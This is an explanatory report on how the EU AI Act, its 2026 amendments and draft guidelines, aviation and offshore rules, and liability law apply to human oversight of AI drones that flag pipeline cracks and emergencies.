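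The Act requires prior approval in one case, when software identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data. Two people must then normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to other high-risk systems, so a drone that sends alarms under supervision could probably comply with Article 14.

A drone warning system could fail to meet human oversight requirements even if a person approves every alarm. If she has 29 seconds per picture and never learns what the software didn't flag, she can't notice that it has started missing cracks. A supervisor who approves no alarms but audits a sample of unflagged pictures each week is more likely to notice.

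### Would a drone's alarm count as high-risk?

For pipelines, whether a person should check an alarm before it goes out depends mostly on whether the software is a "safety component" of critical infrastructure. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

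A crack detector seems to fit that definition, but under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the user must also be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. The category covers gas supply, including transmission, but not oil pipelines. The same detector could therefore be high-risk on a gas pipeline but fall outside this category on an oil pipeline.

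The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and *Essential Services* give examples of how the Commission would classify particular systems. *Essential Services* covers software that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities.

| System | High-risk? | Commission's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | If it fails, a coming collapse could go undetected |
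| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems still work independently |
| Patrol robot in a heating plant | No | It can detect problems but can't intervene |
| Warning of a coming outage, sent to a grid control centre | No | It is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself |
| Wildfire system that automatically triggers dispatch | Yes | It helps decide when and where crews go |
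| Early indications of a disaster, with no link to dispatch | No | It only forecasts |
| Drone and sensor data for a commander at the scene | Exempt | It presents facts without ranking casualties |

These examples suggest that the high-risk rules will often not apply to a drone that only reports damage to a control room. But the Commission's reasoning is inconsistent. For the electricity grid, it notes that a wrong warning wouldn't cause an outage, which is true of false alarms but doesn't cover missed ones. For the bridge, the Commission treats the system as high-risk because of missed alarms, even though it describes the system as an additional safeguard.

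The pipeline example is also debatable. The draft guidelines list the detection of worn parts as a possible safety function but exclude predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline. One difference is that the excluded software analyses operating data while other safety systems remain in place. The guidelines also call for considering whether a backup could prevent the harm. As with the usage levels in TR 5469, the same software could therefore move into a stricter class if a gas company cancelled its other inspections.

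A system can be high-risk even if a person has to approve its output. The Commission considers the wildfire system in the table high-risk, although it supports staff and doesn't replace their decisions. Human approval can matter in less direct cases, such as software that interprets weather data to help position firefighters before a probable emergency. The Commission exempts this software partly because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result.

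Whale alarms appear to fit neither category. The guidelines' definition of road traffic excludes waterways, and setting a speed limit for ships isn't dispatching an emergency service.

The guidelines are a draft and could change. Consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The final version won't be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

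#### The postponed dates

As of October 2026, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, doesn't yet apply to any of these drones. The Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A gas company that started using a warning drone in November 2027 could therefore keep running it unchanged without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a fire service, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Norway is outside the EU and adopts such laws through the European Economic Area agreement, so its dates may differ.

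### Aviation and offshore rules

For uncrewed aircraft, the Act leaves most of the detail to aviation law. Under the Omnibus, regulators writing several kinds of aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when AI serves as a safety component. This matters much more for collision avoidance than for software that looks for fires on the ground, because a missed fire doesn't endanger the flight.

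Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, divides AI into three levels. At Level 1 the software assists a person, at Level 2 people and software work as a team, and at Level 3 the software acts with little or no human involvement. A drone that proposes alarms for approval resembles Level 1, and one that sends them under close supervision resembles Level 2. A drone that drops fire suppressant without an operator would be nearer Level 3, which EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning didn't yet cover. The levels help a company describe how people and its software share the work, but they don't specify which alarms need approval.

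Offshore guidance doesn't answer the question either. Neither the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's alarm guide nor the international alarm standard requires a person to approve an alarm before it sounds. Norwegian offshore rules do require a facility's emergency shutdown system to work independently of other systems, so a company can't make that protection depend on a drone's software. The classification company DNV's recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

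### Who answers for an error?

Under Norway's Petroleum Act, the companies that hold an offshore field's production licence are liable if oil from the field pollutes the sea, whether or not they were at fault. They would have to pay if a drone missed a crack, or if it reported the crack and a reviewer rejected the alarm. Depending on the contract, they may be able to recover some of the money from the software's maker.

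People outside the company may have a claim against the maker. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A missed alarm isn't necessarily proof of a defect, particularly if the maker disclosed the miss rate. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a pipeline company couldn't claim under it for its own pipe. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

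When a reviewer approves a false alarm, the mistake is easy to trace to her, which can make her convenient to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. If the company gave the reviewer 100 minutes to check 209 pictures, the company should be held responsible for the result. Fear of blame can also lead a reviewer to approve every alarm rather than risk rejecting a real crack, and the company then pays for a review that removes no false alarms.

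When a drone fails to send an alarm, a reviewer has nothing to check, so responsibility lies with whoever chose the threshold, accepted the test results and decided that other inspections could stop. A company should record those people's names before the first mission, because after a spill everyone involved will have a reason to give a different account of who made those decisions.

It should also keep the pictures, the scores, the software version and a log of messages sent, so an investigator can tell whether the camera never recorded the crack, the software scored it below the threshold, or the alarm was lost on its way to shore. The first might be the fault of whoever planned a mission in murky water. The second points to the software's maker or whoever set the threshold, and the third to whoever was responsible for the link.
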